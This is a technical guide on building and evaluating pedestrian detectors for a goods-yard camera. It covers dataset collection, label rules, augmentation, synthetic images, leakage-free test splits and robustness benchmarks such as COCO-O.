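In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained detectors on just 247 images with 22 kinds of object. They then went back to COCO photographs and checked whether any of each detector's 300 best boxes still covered each object, regardless of the label. For objects outside those 22 kinds, coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 95.1 to 85.1 per cent for Faster R-CNN and from 98.0 to 78.0 per cent for OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector. RF-DETR lost only about one point. The usual test cannot reveal this loss, because accuracy on the new task improved.

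An operator who fine-tunes a person detector keeps "person" on the label list, so the results for objects that stayed on the list are more relevant. At a stricter IoU of 0.7, their coverage on the COCO photographs also fell, by 4 points for RF-DETR, 10 for YOLOX, 12 for Faster R-CNN and 42 for OWLv2. Keeping the label evidently did not protect the detector's ability to box the same kind of object elsewhere. Bui and colleagues did not report people separately, so the size of the effect for a person detector is unknown, but fine-tuning on a few hundred pictures from one yard could improve detection there and weaken it elsewhere.

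Their remedy needs no further training. It mixes the old weights back into the new ones,

*w* = 0.75 *w*(fine-tuned) + 0.25 *w*(pretrained).

This raised coverage in every case tested, on three detectors and two new tasks, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.5 points. The mix has to include the running averages that many networks use to scale their features, which some software stores separately from the trained weights. On the one detector where Bui and colleagues separated the effects of the weights and the averages, most of the benefit came from the averages.

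### What to collect first

A detector with broad pretraining is a sensible starting point, because nearly every experiment above that used broad data as a first stage benefited from it. The operator's own photos, taken with the site's camera, are then most useful if they cover conditions that public images lack. For the yard, that means masked workers in the dark. Photographing many workers a few times each, on several nights, is better than filming a few of them for an hour.

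A rare condition may also need extra weight in training. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training images show masked people in the dark. If the software picks images at random, they make up 2 per cent of what the network trains on. To raise this to 10 per cent, it has to pick each of them about 5.4 times as often as each of the others:

(0.10 / 200) / (0.90 / 9,800) ≈ 5.4.

In 10,000 picks, each rare image then comes up about five times. That is reasonable if the 200 images show 100 people, but if they show only six, the network may learn those six people, and picking the images more often would make this worse. The day and night experiment suggests that a moderate share of rare images is fairly safe, but an operator should raise the share in steps and check the detector's performance in common conditions after each one.

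**Images without people** help when the detector raises false alarms. Braun and colleagues found that posters, reflections in shop windows and clothes were among the main causes of false alarms, and that the share due to posters and reflections grew as the threshold rose. Pictures of the empty site are easy to collect, but they should cover the same cameras, hours and weather as the pictures with people. If every night picture contains someone, the detector can learn to treat darkness as a sign of a person. Someone also has to check that the pictures are empty, given how much harm unlabelled people did.

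### Making the labels agree

Two datasets can both be labelled accurately and still give the same person different boxes. In CityPersons, annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the middle of the feet, and software added a box with a width 0.41 times its height. In EuroCity Persons, annotators drew a tight box around the whole body, so the width varies with the pose.

This hardly affects the score for large people, but it can for small ones. If a person is 50 pixels tall and their tight box is 15 pixels wide, a detector that has learned the CityPersons rule draws a box 20.5 pixels wide. A box of the correct width could be up to 16 pixels too high or too low and still reach an IoU of 0.5, but the limit for the wider box is 10 pixels. Some of the "failures" in a cross-dataset test therefore come from different rules for box width. This probably affects CSP, which always makes a box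 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. With an HRNet backbone, CSP scored 19.6 per cent on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons and 19.4 after training on EuroCity Persons itself. Cascade R-CNN, which can learn any width, improved from 17.4 to 6.9.

Before merging collections, the operator should write down one rule for each of these cases:

- **Hidden bodies:** whether the box covers the full body or only the visible part.
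- **Riders:** whether a cyclist counts as a person, and whether the box includes the bicycle.
- **Seated and lying people:** CityPersons gives seated people only a box around the visible part, and neither benchmark counts them in its main test. A detector for a road crew must count them.
- **Posters, statues and mannequins:** CityPersons marks them as ignore regions, and EuroCity Persons labels posters and reflections as a class of their own.

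Software can make some of the changes, such as setting every box to the same proportions, but it cannot restore missing labels. If one collection leaves seated people unlabeled, someone has to draw boxes around them or mark them as ignore regions.

### Privacy and permission

A person detector doesn't have to identify anyone, but its training images usually show recognisable people. The least intrusive approach is to collect only the conditions that the audit found missing, keep single frames and delete the rest of the video, and limit who can open the files. Faces can be blurred in distant street scenes, where blurring made no significant difference in the tests described earlier, but not in pictures of masks, because it would hide the masks that the detector has to learn. Those pictures should come from volunteers who have agreed to the use and can withdraw. Staff may find it hard to refuse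 an employer, so paid outsiders may be a better choice.

Some publicly downloadable datasets restrict who can use them and for what purpose. For example, EuroCity Persons is available only to academic and non-profit organisations for non-commercial research. People in pictures from the web have usually not consented to being included in a dataset.

### How harmful mixing shows

Training Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman instead of Caltech's own training images cut its error on Caltech from 6.2 to 3.4 per cent for mostly visible people, but raised it from 7.4 to 11.2 per cent for small people. CrowdHuman would be a poor replacement for a camera's own images if the camera has to find people far away.

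The same training sequence can also help one detector and harm another, so developers need to test it on each. Fine-tuning on EuroCity Persons after CrowdHuman lowered Cascade R-CNN's error on Caltech from 3.4 to 2.9 per cent. In the 2022 study, it more than doubled CSP's error, from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent. Hasan and colleagues do not explain this, but the box rules may be involved.

The way in which a detector gets worse gives a clue to the cause:

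| After adding a dataset | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More misses among small people only | The new images show people larger | Compare heights in pixels |
| Same score at an IoU of 0.5, lower at 0.75 | Different rules for boxes | Relabel 200 people under one rule |
| Lower confidence for people everywhere | People without boxes in the new images | Run the old detector on them and look at confident boxes that match no label |
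| More false alarms on posters | The new labels count pictures of people | Search the labels for posters and mannequins |
| The new site improves, the old one gets worse | The new images outnumber the old | Pick old images more often |

To find out which dataset is responsible, the developer trains once with everything, then again with each dataset left out in turn. Every version needs several runs and should get the same number of training steps, because otherwise the larger mixture may do better only because it trained for longer. Added data can also shift all the confidence scores, so the developer should set each version's threshold to give the same number of false alarms per image. In an invented example, adding a web collection lowers the yard's overall miss rate from 9 to 8 per cent at 0.1 false alarms per image, but raises the miss rate for masked people in the dark from 15 to 22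 per cent. The forklift would be better off without that collection.

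## Augmentation and synthetic images

Some gaps in the training data are hard to fill with photographs. Masked workers kneeling in front of a forklift at night are rare, and staging the scene takes time and may be dangerous. A developer can instead alter existing training images, which is known as augmentation, or produce new ones with a simulator or an image generator. Either way, the people's positions are usually already known, so nobody has to draw new boxes. But a detector trained on artificial images may learn to handle those images without getting better at detecting people in the real conditions.

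### Matching the change to the gap

| Gap in the training data | Change to the images | Effect on the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, noisy or compressed video | Imitate the movement, the sensor and the encoder, in that order | None, unless someone becomes invisible |
| Dim or coloured light | Scale the brightness of each colour | None, unless someone becomes invisible |
| Covered faces or bodies | Erase patches or paste masks onto faces | None, unless a patch hides someone completely |
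| Rare people or places | Paste people into other scenes | A new box for each pasted person, and a check on anyone now hidden |
| Reliance on texture | Repaint the image in another style, or blend several altered versions | None if the outlines stay in place |

The simplest way to imitate a partly covered person is to erase part of the image. CutOut fills a random rectangle with a plain colour, so the detector cannot always depend on the same part of the body. A random rectangle seldom lands on a face, so aiming some of the patches at the lower half of the head imitates masks better.

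To paste a mask onto a face, a program finds the eyes, nose and chin, stretches a picture of a mask to fit them, and matches the mask's brightness and blur to the face. It should vary the mask's colour, height and type, since face detectors reacted very differently to such details. Because the program has to find the face first, it mostly adds masks to people who are clearly visible and facing the camera, and leaves those who are hardest to detect without masks. There seem to be few, if any, published measurements of how much pasted masks help a person detector.

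To paste a whole person, software cuts the body out along its outline and puts it into another scene at a plausible size. If the camera is level and the ground is flat, someone of height *H* whose feet are *d* pixels below the horizon should be *dH*/*h* pixels tall, where *h* is the camera's height. For example, if the camera is 2.5 metres high and the feet are 200 pixels below the horizon, a 1.7-metre person should be 136 pixels tall. The pasted body also needs a shadow and the same light, blur and grain as its surroundings.

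Style transfer keeps the shapes in a photograph but replaces its textures and colours, often with those of a painting. A common version passes both pictures through a network and changes each feature *f* of the photograph to

σₚ(*f* − μ)/σ + μₚ,

where μ and σ are the feature's average and spread in the photograph, and μₚ and σₚ are those in the painting. A second network turns the result back into a picture. A detector that has seen the same pedestrian in many textures has less reason to depend on any one of them.

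Other methods mix images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review several in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. Mixup lays one image over another and keeps the boxes from both. Mosaic joins parts of several images in a grid, which weakens the link between people and their usual backgrounds. AugMix, designed for networks that name the object in a picture, blends several altered versions of one image.

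### Adding noise the way a camera does

Many training programs, like the basic benchmark, add noise of the same strength to every pixel of a finished photograph. Imitating real sensor noise takes five steps.

The first step is to undo the camera's tone curve, which brightens dark areas for display. With a typical curve, output = 255 × light^(1/2.2), a pixel value of 128 corresponds to 22 per cent of the maximum light, not half. Raw files don't need this step. For finished photographs the result is only approximate, because the camera has rounded the values and cut off the brightest ones.

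The second step is to convert the values into electrons and multiply them by *p*, the share of the light that should remain. This also shrinks the noise already in the picture, by more than a real loss of light would. The third step adds the missing noise. For a pixel that collected *N* electrons, with a read noise of *r* electrons, the variance to add is

*p*(1 − *p*)*N* + (1 − *p*²)*r*².

Suppose the read noise is 3 electrons and the software dims a pixel from 1,000 electrons to 25. A real pixel with 25 electrons has a variance of 25 + 9 = 34. The dimmed pixel has a variance of only 0.6, so the formula adds the other 33.4. Some programs treat the original photograph as free of noise and add the full 34, which makes little difference here. The error is larger for a dark area dimmed from 100 electrons to 50, where the variance should be 59. The dimmed original already has a variance of 27,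 so adding the full 59 makes the total 46 per cent too high.

The fourth step is to repeat the camera's processing, using the gain it would set at night and applying compression last. Other settings matter less. When Pais and colleagues also matched the black level and read noise of the night pictures, the score stayed at 31 AP. The fifth step is to check that each box still contains a visible person.

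Uniform noise imitates camera noise better by day than by night. By day, if white corresponds to 10,000 electrons, the tone curve above happens to even out the grain, to 1.3 brightness levels in a dark area and 1.2 in a medium one. At night, if white corresponds to only 200 electrons, the grain is about 13 levels in the dark area and 9 in the medium one. Adding uniform noise also leaves the picture as bright as before.

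Blur needs a similar correction. Movement smears the light before the sensor measures it, so it does not smooth the read noise, but blurring a finished photograph does. Averaging five neighbouring pixels, for example, removes four-fifths of the noise variance, and the software has to add most of it back.

*Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) tested these corrections on a person detector. The detector was trained on 18,880 pictures taken mostly in normal light and tested on 2,800 that were extremely dark or had extreme contrast, about half of them with strong camera shake. The table shows AP when training included changes in colour, brightness and blur.

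| Changes made in training | Simple tone curve | Tuned tone curve | Full camera processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After processing | 20.4 | – | 46.8 |
| Before processing, no noise correction | 43.3 | 43.8 | – |
| Before processing, noise corrected for brightness only | 43.4 | 47.9 | – |
| Before processing, noise corrected for brightness and blur | 45.3 | 48.3 | – |

Yoshimura and colleagues conclude that their method doubles accuracy, from 20.4 to 45.3. That comparison is rather generous, because they chose the strength of the changes made after processing to suit full camera processing, then applied the same strength with the simple curve. Their range allowed dividing the finished values by 10, which on that curve corresponds to dividing the light by 100,000. The best version of the method gains 1.5 points over full camera processing. The noise correction adds 2 points with the simple curve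 and 4.5 with the tuned one. The scores from their search for the best strengths are identical to the final scores, so they apparently chose the strengths using the test images.

The method is therefore worth using when a developer has raw files and a noisy camera. With finished photographs from an unknown camera, the developer has to guess the tone curve and gain, which may remove much of the advantage.

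### Results for pedestrian detectors

Cygert and Czyżewski (2020) give the most detailed comparison of augmentations for pedestrians in *Toward Robust Pedestrian Detection With Data Augmentation*. They trained Faster R-CNN on the daytime streets of CityPersons, five times with each augmentation. They then tested it on clean images, on the 15 standard corruptions, and on day and night images from EuroCity Persons, which were new to the detector. Their own method restyles one rectangle, 30 per cent as wide and as high as the image, to look like a painting. Cygert's thesis, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning Algorithms for Visual Recognition* (2021), gives the full results. The table shows log-average miss rates in per cent.

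| Augmentation | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | New streets, day | New streets, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 17.9 | 94.7 | 69.6 | 54.1 | 51.8 | 25.1 | 45.5 |
| Erased patch | 16.9 | 91.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 21.9 | 41.3 |
| Stylised images only | 24.0 | 78.0 | 63.9 | 49.3 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Stylised and clean images, half each | 17.8 | 76.1 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 30.7 |
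| Stylised patch | 16.1 | 76.2 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Strong noise, whole image | 21.2 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.1 | 32.2 |
| Strong noise in a patch | 16.4 | 45.7 | 63.7 | 48.9 | 41.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 |
| Stylised patch and noisy patch | 16.3 | 47.6 | 61.6 | 42.7 | 40.5 | 20.4 | 26.1 |

The last combination cut the error at night from 45.5 to 26.1 per cent without any night images in training, a large gain for a method that needs no new photographs. The detector still did worse at night than by day, but the gap on the new streets shrank from 20 points to 6.

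Strong changes to whole images increased the error on clean images from 17.9 to 24.0 per cent when every training image was stylised, and to 21.2 per cent with strong noise. Changing only a patch reduced the error slightly below 17.9 per cent. Cygert and Czyżewski chose the patch size by its effect on CityPersons, which may make that result look slightly better than it should.

Augmentation also made confidence scores more reliable. With standard training, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its precision grew from 14.7 points by day to 19.9 at night, because the scores of many confident detections at night were too low. With stylised patches, the gap hardly changed from day to night. A stable gap matters to an operator who sets a threshold by day and keeps it at night.

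These detectors are now old, so the exact gains may not carry over to newer ones. But the YOLO models from 2024 and later that Becker and colleagues tested still lose accuracy on the same corruptions.

### General robustness or practice on one kind of damage?

One view is that augmentation forces a detector to rely on more robust features, such as the overall shape of a body, so it should also help with corruptions that were not in the training images. The opposing view is that the detector only adapts to the particular changes it was trained on, in which case augmentation would do little for other corruptions.

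Style transfer supports the first view. It imitates none of the 15 corruptions, yet training with stylised patches lowered the error on 14 of them. The exception was elastic distortion, which bends the image. On this corruption, the detector with standard training had an error of 14.5 per cent, lower than its 17.9 per cent on clean images, so the 14.5 figure may be a mistake.

But training on the corruption itself helped far more. Training with stylised images cut the error under noise by about 19 points, whereas training with strong noise cut it by 55. The effects of that noise training on other conditions test the dispute more directly. The table shows these effects, calculated from Cygert's results, as percentage-point changes in log-average miss rate for Faster R-CNN and for CSP, the pedestrian detector with a fixed box shape.

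| Test | Faster R-CNN | CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (in training) | −55.4 | −60.9 |
| Digital effects | −13.3 | −13.6 |
| Blur | −9.4 | −7.9 |
| Weather | −4.5 | +6.7 |
| New streets, night | −13.3 | +5.5 |
| New streets, day | +1.1 | +10.1 |
| Clean images | +3.3 | +5.6 |

The gain on types of damage not used in training was at most a quarter of the gain on noise, and the same training made CSP worse under several conditions. A plausible explanation is that training on noise makes the network rely less on fine detail. This should also help with compression and pixelation, which are among the digital effects, because they damage fine detail too. Fog mainly reduces the contrast between large areas, so a network that relies less on fine detail may have even less information to use. The strength of the noise also matters. When the noise covered only a patch, CSP's error on the new streets at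 night fell from 60.8 to 47.2 per cent.

Training on a simulated condition does not guarantee that a detector will work in the real one. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, training on simulated darkness helped in simulated darkness but hardly at all on real night images.

A newer experiment, *RESBev*, seems at first to favour general robustness. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a module for car systems that combine images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack. They then tested it on disturbances that were not in the training data: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third kind of attack. In one such system, the module raised the overlap between predicted and actual vehicles on the map from 10.0 to 29.0 per cent for the disturbances used in training and from 9.2 to 28.8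 per cent for the new ones. The score on clean images was 33.0 without the module and 33.3 with it.

The protocol is sound, but we can learn little about augmentation from the result. The module predicts the current map from the previous frame and the car's movement, then corrects it with the current images. On the practised disturbances, the prediction alone scored 26.7, without using the damaged current images. The full module scored between 28.3 and 28.4 on all seven natural disturbances, which strongly suggests that it relied mostly on the earlier frame. That is useful for a moving car, but a detector that processes single images has no earlier frame to use. Some of the new disturbances also resemble the practised ones. For example, brightening and darkening both multiply the pixel values by a factor.

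The evidence suggests that augmentation helps most with the change it imitates and somewhat with changes that damage the same features, while its effect on other changes is unpredictable. A developer can check this by leaving a whole family of corruptions, such as all kinds of noise, out of training, testing on that family, and then repeating the process with a different family. Leaving out one kind of noise while training on another is too easy a test.

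### Rendered and generated people

A simulator can produce any combination of clothing, posture, place and light, along with exact bounding boxes, but detectors trained only on such images tend to do badly on real ones.

Two extreme examples come from sensors other than ordinary cameras. *UnrealEvent* (2026) trained a detector for an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. On real streets the detector missed about 90 per cent of pedestrians. Every simulated pedestrian had the same body and default appearance, but the detector also missed 87 per cent of vehicles, so this cannot be the whole cause. The paper also mentions differences in noise, signal density and scene complexity. When the detector did find someone, its confidence was between 0.63 and 0.70 and the box fitted well, so its detections alone would not have revealed the problem.

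*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) reports the opposite error in a roadside lidar detector. On real data, two-thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes were on unlabelled objects such as bollards, bins, shrubs and parked bicycles. The simulated streets had no such objects, so training on them had not taught the detector to distinguish these objects from people. The remedy was to add eight kinds of street clutter to the simulated background. The simulated walkers were all between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall, which leaves out children.

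For ordinary cameras, a developer can render a scene and then use an image generator to make it look like a photograph. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that converting simulated driving scenes this way made the average precision of a 3D object detector trained on them nearly five times as high. The figure covers several kinds of object, so the gain may differ for people. A detector trained on photographs still scored lower on the converted images (32.0) than on real ones (52.2), though higher than on the raw renderings (24.8).

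The generator can also distort the people in an image. Azer and Flohr (2026) point out in *BodyBridge* that a correct box does not fix limb position or facing direction, so a generated pedestrian can look convincing and still have the wrong pose. They added about 900 generated frames to real street images from the KITTI collection and trained a small YOLO11 detector six times on each of nine versions, which had the same frames and boxes and differed only in the appearance of the pixels. The best version had almost no effect on pedestrian detection, while the worse ones lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

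This sobering result is probably the most relevant recent one for a person detector. Generated people could still be useful, because the frames contained ordinary street scenes, which KITTI already has plenty of. The benefit might be larger for a condition missing from the real images, but the experiment did not test this. The versions with more accurate poses generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but the experiment does not prove that pose was the cause.

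Researchers disagree about whether variety or realism matters more. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more varied simulated images helped more than more realistic ones. The fivefold gain from translation suggests realism matters more, but that comparison used the same scenes throughout and started from crude renderings. Azer and Flohr found that training their generator on more real video made people look more natural but their poses less accurate. It seems reasonable to make the images good enough that a detector trained on photographs finds most of the people in them, and to spend the remaining effort on variety.

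There is more agreement that a few real images help a lot. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that even small shares of real data markedly improved results, again with an event camera. Hofmeijer and colleagues report similar findings for military vehicles and suggest that real images correct shortcuts based on flaws in the simulation. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and simulated images differ mainly in their later layers. If so, a network can learn edges and simple patterns from simulated images, and a few real images are enough to change how it combines them.

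### How augmentation goes wrong

**Unrealistic masks.** A pasted mask may float beside a turned face, stay bright in a dark picture or have sharper edges than anything around it. The problem shows when a detector finds people in pasted masks but misses the same people in real ones. Photographing thirty volunteers with a real mask and again without one, then pasting a mask onto the second photo, is enough to reveal a large difference in detection.

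Altered images sometimes no longer show a person whose box is still in the labels. An erased patch can cover someone completely. On the 2,048-by-1,024-pixel CityPersons images, a patch of the size Cygert and Czyżewski used measures 614 by 307 pixels, larger than most pedestrians. Extreme darkness can also hide people, and an image generator may leave a person out. Training then teaches the detector to report people where none are visible, and a typical sign is more false alarms on dark or blank areas. To check for this, a developer can mix 200 altered boxes with 50 empty patches and ask two people which ones contain someone. The developer should brighten the images first, because Yoshimura and colleagues had to adjust many of their dark test images several times before they could see everyone. Boxes that fail the check should become ignore regions.

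**Artefacts that become cues.** If people are the only objects pasted into the training images, a detector can learn to use the pasted edges to recognise them. Models trained on blurred faces apparently learned a similar shortcut, as described earlier. A higher score on altered images than on untouched ones suggests this problem. A direct test is to paste bins and signposts into empty scenes by the same method. If the detector reports people there, pasting such objects into the training images as well should weaken the cue.

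Augmentation can lower accuracy if it is too strong. When Yoshimura and colleagues altered images after full camera processing, blur of up to 3 pixels gave 46.8 AP and blur of up to 13 pixels gave 37.9. When they altered images before processing, letting the light drop to 1 per cent gave 40.4 AP and letting it drop to 0.5 per cent gave 35.8. A falling score on clean images is the sign of excessive strength, and it often appears before the score on damaged images stops improving. It is safer to start with the range measured at the site and widen it in steps.

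### Comparing real, augmented and generated images

As with added datasets, every version needs the same amount of training. Fifty passes through 10,000 images make 500,000 presentations, and adding 1,000 images without changing the number of passes raises the total to 550,000. A fair comparison fixes the number of presentations, the share that come from the added images, and the starting network. It also gives every version the same number of attempts to tune its settings, using images outside the final test.

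For the goods yard, the developer could compare seven versions. All use the same 10,000 photographs and a total of 550,000 presentations. In every version except the first, 10 per cent of those presentations come from the added images. The final test uses only real photographs, at a threshold that gives 0.1 false alarms per image. The miss rates below are invented, and each represents an average over five training runs.

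| Added images | Missed, masked in the dark | Missed, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8% |
| 1,000 night photographs with pasted masks | 31% | 8% |
| 1,000 generated, bare-faced people at night | 37% | 9% |
| 1,000 generated, masked people at night | 34% | 9% |
| 1,000 real, masked people at night | 18% | 8% |
| 200 real and 800 generated, masked people at night | 20% | 8% |
| 200 real, masked people at night | 21% | 8% |

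The generated images of masked people lower the miss rate by 6 points, but generated images of bare-faced people lower it by 3, so only half of the gain comes from the masks. The mixture of real and generated images does almost as well as 1,000 real photographs, but the last row shows that nearly all of its gain comes from the 200 real photographs. If the test contains 500 masked people in the dark, the remaining difference of 1 point amounts to five people, which is well within the variation between training runs.

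The developer should then compare the versions by cost. If a real photograph costs £3 to take and label, the first 200 cost £600 and reduce the miss rate by 19 points. The next 800 cost £2,400 and reduce it by another 3 points, which may still be worth the money for the forklift's camera.

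## Testing on conditions absent from training

A badly chosen test can make a detector look more than twice as good as it is. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) describes two YOLO detectors trained to find river litter in pictures from fixed cameras. When the pictures were split at random into training and test sets, the detectors scored 67.2 and 74.7 AP. After the detectors were retrained with near-identical pictures kept in the same set, they scored 26.1 and 30.6. The new test may also have been harder in other ways, but an error that large would hide most of what an operator gains from better training data.

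The inflated scores come from leakage, meaning that information from the test data has reached the training data. A camera that records 25 frames per second takes dozens of almost identical pictures of each passer-by. If frame 100 is used for training and frame 101 for testing, the detector can succeed just by recognising a picture nearly the same as one it was trained on.

### Splitting by person, camera, site and date

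A dataset should therefore never be split frame by frame. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, grouped pictures by event and kept each event within one set. Depending on the camera, it identified events by a code in the file name, blocks of ten consecutive frame numbers or ten-minute windows. A later check found no near-copies across the sets, but 16 to 18 per cent of the validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image, but showed a different animal.

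Training and test images can share a camera view if the detector will stay in that spot for years. The test then needs only new people and new dates. A detector meant for other yards needs a test at yards it has never trained on. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two large driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which cars pass the same places in the training and test sets. Models that draw road maps from these recordings did significantly worse once researchers separated the sets geographically.

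File names don't show every link between videos, such as when two cameras film the same doorway. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) adds a step that compares the images. A pretrained network gives each video an average embedding. Software links any two videos whose embeddings are more similar than a set limit, and groups all videos that are connected directly or through other videos. It then divides the groups among the parts of the dataset so that each part has a similar mix of objects. On VisDrone, a collection of 10,209 drone images from 288 videos, this cut leakage by 98.5 per cent compared with a random split. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the same kind of embedding was apparently used both to form the groups and to count the near-copies.

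Splitting by several factors at once uses up a lot of data. Suppose the goods yard has the same number of pictures of each of 60 workers on each of 20 nights, with one worker per picture, and the operator reserves 15 workers and 5 nights for the test.

| | 15 training nights | 5 test nights |
|---|---|---|
| 45 training workers | 56% of pictures, for training | 19%, set aside |
| 15 test workers | 19%, set aside | 6%, for the final test |

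The pictures set aside can't be used for training, but they help explain a bad result. If the detector misses new workers on familiar nights but finds familiar workers on new nights, it has overfit to the workers in its training data.

### The test plan

Once the groups are settled, the operator can write the plan, and has to do so before there are any results, because every step is easy to change afterwards to suit the results.

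1. Divide the groups into three parts. The detector trains on one, the developer uses another to choose settings, and the last stays closed until the end.
2. Train extra versions that each leave out one whole condition, and test them on that condition.
3. Fix the threshold on the part used for settings, for example at 0.1 false alarms per image, and keep it for the test. Count false alarms in the test as well, since they can rise at a new site even if the threshold stays the same.
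4. Write down the pass mark: the miss rate allowed in each condition, the false-alarm rate, the smallest person who counts and the overlap a box needs.
5. Report every condition with its number of people, and name the worst.

Testing a version trained without masked workers gives an idea of how the detector will cope with face coverings that nobody thought of. The operator can repeat this with balaclavas and hoods, then train the final version on everything, including the masked workers it is known to encounter. The operator has to leave out similar coverings together, as with the families of corruptions in the augmentation tests.

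Here too, an average can hide a high miss rate in a small group. If a detector misses 5 per cent of people without masks and 40 per cent of people with masks, its overall miss rate at a site where 95 per cent of people wear no mask is only 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 6.75 per cent.

Relying on the average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong fix. Reducing the miss rate for masked people to 5 per cent would lower the overall rate to 5 per cent. Improving only the bare-faced group, from 5 to 3 per cent, would lower the overall rate to 4.85 per cent. A developer comparing the averages would therefore choose the second version, even though it still misses 40 per cent of masked people.

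The miss rate in the worst condition can also be high by chance. If a detector's true miss rate is 5 per cent in all 20 conditions and each is tested with 50 people, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one condition will show six or more misses, a rate of 12 per cent or higher. The worst condition is therefore worth retesting with new people before developing a remedy, but until then it counts as a failure.

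### How many people a test needs

If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance that the detector finds all of *n* independent people is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. If the detector finds all 299 people in a test, the result therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. To show the same with one miss, the test needs 473 people, and with two misses it needs 628. Showing that the miss rate is below 5 per cent takes only 59 people if the detector misses none.

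Such a test is hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of finding all 299 people. An operator who expects a narrow pass should plan a larger test that allows a few misses. The number of people has to stay fixed, because adding more after each failure until the detector passes invalidates the 95 per cent confidence level.

As in the paired mask test, repeated pictures of the same person add less evidence than pictures of new people. If there are *m* frames of each person and the results for two frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* frames carry about as much information as

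*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 300 people with ten frames each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. Recording 100 frames of each person would give 30,000 frames but raise the figure only to 594, and no number of frames could take it above 600.

The formula works best for averages. For a claim such as "no miss among 299", it is safer to count people and define when a person counts as missed, for instance when the detector fails to find them for a full second. Nights and cameras need to be counted too, because 300 people filmed on one clear evening still cover only that evening's conditions.

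### COCO-O and OOD-CV

Developers can also use public test sets with natural shifts to compare detectors before anyone has photographed the site. Unlike the corruption benchmarks, these sets contain real pictures that differ from the training images.

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 web images showing COCO's 80 kinds of object under six shifts, and labelled them with 26,624 boxes. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO fell from about 37 AP on COCO to an average of about 16 on these images, a drop of 55.7 per cent. It scored 25.1 in bad weather, 23.3 on paintings, 16.3 on handmade objects such as toys and origami, 13.9 on cartoons, 10.1 on tattoos and 9.8 on sketches.

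Only the weather images in COCO-O look much like the scenes where a person detector is used. Some of the others reward detections that an operator doesn't want. COCO-O counts a drawn person as a person to find, but a camera in a shopping street should ignore people on posters. A detector with a high total score could therefore raise more false alarms, so the weather score is worth checking separately.

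In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to change one factor at a time: shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather. They discarded pictures in which several factors were unusual, and three annotators removed training images that looked too much like the test images. The ten kinds of object are all rigid, such as cars and motorbikes, so people are not included.

The effect of each factor depended on the task. Unusual weather lowered an image classifier's score the most, by 16 percentage points, while unusual surroundings lowered it by only 6.5. For detectors, unusual surroundings and shapes did the most harm. This is partly because the classifier worked on pictures cropped to the object, which left little background to rely on, whereas a detector has to search the whole image. Results from image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to which conditions will make a person detector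 less accurate.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate detector usually scores higher on shifted images too, simply because it is better in general. To separate this from resistance to the shift, Mao and colleagues fitted a line through the scores of 11 older detectors. COCO-O scores rose by about 0.45 points for each point on COCO, so they define effective robustness as

ER = AP(COCO-O) − 0.45 × AP(COCO).

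A detector that scores 40 on COCO and 18 on COCO-O has an effective robustness of 0, as does one that scores 60 on COCO and 27 on COCO-O. A detector that scores 40 and 28 has an effective robustness of +10.

Effective robustness shows when an improvement helps mainly on familiar images. DETR scored 4.6 points more than Faster R-CNN on COCO but only 0.7 more on COCO-O, so its effective robustness was −1.8. Training Faster R-CNN on stylised images lowered its COCO score from 37.4 to 36.1 but raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4.

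Detectors' scores now differ greatly. The first two results in the table are from 2023, and one is for EVA, which ranked first in *COCO-O* (2023). The newer scores come from *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), *SAM 3* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025). For SAM 3 and the two versions of OWLv2, the values in the last column were calculated by applying the formula to the published scores.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
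|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| YOLOE (v11-L) | 45.1 | 18.8 | −1.5 |
| YOLO-World (v2.1-L) | 46.0 | 27.3 | +6.6 |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.7 |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | +24.9 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | +25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | +3.2 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |
| Detector built on DINOv3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |

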